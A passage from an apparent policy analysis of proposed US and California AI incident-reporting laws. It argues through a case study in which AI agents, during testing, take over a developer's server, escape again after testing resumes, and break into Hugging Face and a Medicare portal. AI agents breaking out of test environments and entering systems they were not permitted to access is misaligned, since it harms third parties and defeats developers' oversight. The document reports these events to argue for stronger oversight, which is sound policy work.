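As well as the agents' activity, the list should include records of safeguards, approvals and the channels staff use to raise concerns, as Sidhu and colleagues propose. In OpenAI's case, these records might show who let the hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June, and what that person had been told. Investigators may also need a working copy of the model, which METR did not have.

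Keeping all records would be expensive and would threaten users' privacy, since people tell chatbots about their health, families and employers. Legislators can reduce this risk by setting different retention periods for different records. Logs of internal tests contain far fewer private conversations than logs of a public chatbot, so developers could keep test logs for years and delete customers' chats much sooner, unless a chat was part of a known incident.

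### Safe harbours

Companies in the United States have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, so legislators largely decide how much a compulsory report can hurt the company that files it.

Moran's bill would give developers broad legal protection for what they report. Nobody could use a report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in any civil, criminal or administrative case. Governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. The bill makes exceptions for enforcing the reporting duty itself and for dealing with a risk to national security or public safety. A victim could still sue using evidence obtained independently of the report.

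The protection for the report is defensible, because engineers may write more frankly if a plaintiff's lawyer cannot quote them. The ban on regulatory use goes too far. If a company reported the same careless mistake five times, the Commerce Department would have to show a risk to national security or public safety before it could act on the reports. That is hard to reconcile with GovAI's recommendation that somebody make sure the company fixes its failures.

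Hashim and colleagues write that the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from three members of the House, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would give companies more reason to prevent break-ins, but also more reason not to disclose them. A law that combined this liability with incident reporting would need to specify which reported information a court may see.

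GovAI suggests pilot schemes, which seem wise because little is known about how safe harbours affect AI companies. A pilot could protect a report only if the company filed it on time, left out nothing important and told the victim. Courts would still have access to the company's original logs. If companies reported no more under the pilot than before, legislators could let the protection lapse. IAPS has also proposed a financial incentive, in which developers joining a voluntary scheme pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith.

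### Following up on fixes

OpenAI resumed testing two days after it discovered that its software server had been taken over, and agents got out again the next day. GovAI's proposal would require developers to plan how to fix a failure, have someone check that they carried out the plan, and share the lessons across the industry. In July, such a rule might have kept testing paused until OpenAI had explained what failed and someone outside the team had tried to break the fix.

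In aviation, when the NTSB sends the Department of Transportation a recommendation, the department has 90 days to say whether it will adopt it and must explain any refusal. A similar rule for AI developers would need a much shorter deadline, since a dangerous test can resume within days.

Paperwork can also give false reassurance. Officials may mistake a completed plan for a solved problem, or a year without reports for a year without incidents. The second mistake would be easy to make in California, where no company is publicly known to have filed a critical safety incident report. Regulators can guard against both mistakes by publishing how many reports they receive and how many fixes remain unfinished. They can also have outsiders test the most important repairs, as METR and Redwood staff tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents.

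### The bills before Congress

Congress had passed none of the main proposals by early December 2026.

| Bill | Status | What it would do about incidents | Recipient and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced in the House | Require reports of evasive behaviour, thefts of weights, dangerous capabilities and some near misses | Commerce Department, 7 days |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Introduced in the House on 23 July and sent to committee. A revised version followed | Require reports of critical safety incidents, mostly without any need for injury | New Commerce under secretary, 72 hours |
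| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Require incident reports and put government evaluators inside companies | Deadline not announced |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | No incident deadline announced |

The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), borrows California's four kinds of critical safety incident but drops the requirement of death or injury for stolen model weights and loss of control, so a theft would be reportable even if no one had been hurt. The bill keeps California's clause on deception, including the exclusion for tests designed to elicit it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a June draft left deception out. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, gives the deadline as 72 hours.

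The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes a duty to report incidents that would cover all frontier developers. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the duty. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, compared with $2 million per day in Moran's bill.

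Daily penalties would give companies a stronger financial reason to report on time. If OpenAI had told the Commerce Department about the Medicare break-in on 10 September, the day it emailed Australia, it would have been 22 days late under Moran's bill and 26 days late under the July FRONTIER Act. The maximum penalties would have been $44 million and $26 million, compared with $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

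Many advocates of AI regulation opposed the original FRONTIER Act because it would have stopped states from adding their own rules on incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that, as written, its sweeping limits on state law made it worse than nothing. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

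That objection is now much weaker, because Hashim and colleagues report that the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act all leave stronger state laws in place. But Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally sponsored the revision.

The groups' other criticism still applies to the FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards. They argue that transparency will keep falling short without such standards, because a company could report an incident faithfully and continue working the same way.

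The SAFE AI Act goes further by having government evaluators test models before both internal and external use, so officials might see a problem without waiting for a report. Its sponsors include a Republican, Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Sara Jacobs's office, 2026) describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Its weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if it passed in January 2027 they would begin in mid-2028.

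Senator Adam Schiff, who is behind the MONITOR Act, wrote in September that independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising ideas he had heard (Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His bill relies on independent organisations to check models, and the government would decide whether a company could release them. That decision would come too late to catch an agent that escapes during training.

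All these bills face a nearer deadline, because any that have not passed when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse unless a member introduces them again. Moran's bill would also need the Commerce Department to decide which developers it covers. The department would have 180 days to do this, but the federal rule on cyber incidents shows how far such deadlines can slip.

### OpenAI's proposed changes to SB 53

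On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computers or reading confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

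OpenAI's security team had documented such an incident, the Medicare break-in, at least nine days earlier, and the company had not yet told Australia. The request still addresses a real weakness, because better monitoring could have revealed the break-in sooner. But monitoring alone would not have obliged OpenAI to tell anyone what it found. To require disclosure, California would also have to change its definition of a critical safety incident.

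Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but he accepted that the safeguards might be necessary anyway. OpenAI said its improvements had needed "substantial engineering work" and had delayed research. In 2025 it had warned California's governor that young companies often cannot absorb such costs.

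Legislators can exempt most small companies by applying the rules only above a threshold of computing power or capability, as SB 53 and Moran's bill do. They can also set separate requirements for reporting and monitoring, since a company can write a report in a few hours but needs engineers and computing power to monitor every training run. It would be reasonable to require reports from every frontier developer and the most expensive monitoring only from the largest, though a small company's agent can break into a server just as easily as a large company's.

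OpenAI's proposal was still only a request in December. On the first day of their new session that month, California legislators introduced several AI bills, including ones on self-improving AI and independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

### Which reports the proposals would have produced

The agents' takeover of OpenAI's server shows how much the deadline matters. Responders found it on 5 July, and agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems by 11 July. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July and Moran's seven-day deadline on 12 July, both after that intrusion. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 8 July, the day the agents got out again. An official who read it at once would have had about three days to ask why OpenAI had resumed testing.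 But the bill would have let the official stop the test only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and it defines catastrophic risk on much the same scale as SB 53 does.

The messages that OpenAI's staff noticed in late May would have given officials about six weeks, if the company had recognised them as reportable.

In the Medicare case, every mandatory proposal would have given the facts to an American official in August, but none would have required that official to tell Australia. Moran's bill lets the Commerce Department share reports with other agencies, including the intelligence services, but does not mention foreign governments or victims. A separate duty to tell the owner of the affected system would have helped Services Australia more than any of these reports.

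Moran's bill might even have required Anthropic to report that its models were speeding up its research, because the bill covers some capabilities as well as events. A developer would have to report evidence that a model can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research when "unprompted", if the developer believes the implications for national security or public safety could be serious. Anthropic could have argued that its models were not "unprompted", because they speed up research when its staff ask them to.

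Neither Moran's bill nor the FRONTIER Act is likely to cover a teenager's suicide after months of chatbot conversations, or a biased hiring tool. Dixon and Frase's broader scheme would give families and job applicants somewhere to report such incidents, provided they knew or suspected that AI was involved.

The table assumes each proposal was in force throughout 2026 and counts deadlines from the earliest known date OpenAI noticed the event. The second column adds GovAI's recommendations on near misses and testing to SB 53 and keeps that law's 15-day deadline.

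| Event | SB 53 with GovAI's changes: report to California | Moran's bill: report to the Commerce Department | July FRONTIER Act: report to the Commerce Department | Voluntary and public reports, as Dixon and Frase propose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' messages at OpenAI, late May | Arguably, by mid-June | Probably, by early June | Arguably, within 72 hours | Only from an employee |
| Takeover of OpenAI's server | Yes, by 20 July | Probably, by 12 July | Probably, by 8 July | Only from an employee |
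| Hugging Face attack | Yes, by 4 August | Probably, by 27 July | Yes, by 23 July | From Hugging Face by 13 July, without the developer's name |
| German wiki | Probably, but OpenAI's date of discovery is unknown | Probably, date unknown | Arguably, date unknown | From a moderator in June |
| Medicare portal | Yes, by 27 August | Yes, by 19 August | Probably, by 15 August | Unlikely. The agency had not noticed |
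| Break-ins by Claude, Gemini and Meta's model | Yes, dates unknown | Probably, dates unknown | Probably, dates unknown | Only from victims who noticed |
| Faster research at Anthropic | No | Possibly, in August | Only if Anthropic saw a catastrophic risk | Only from an employee |
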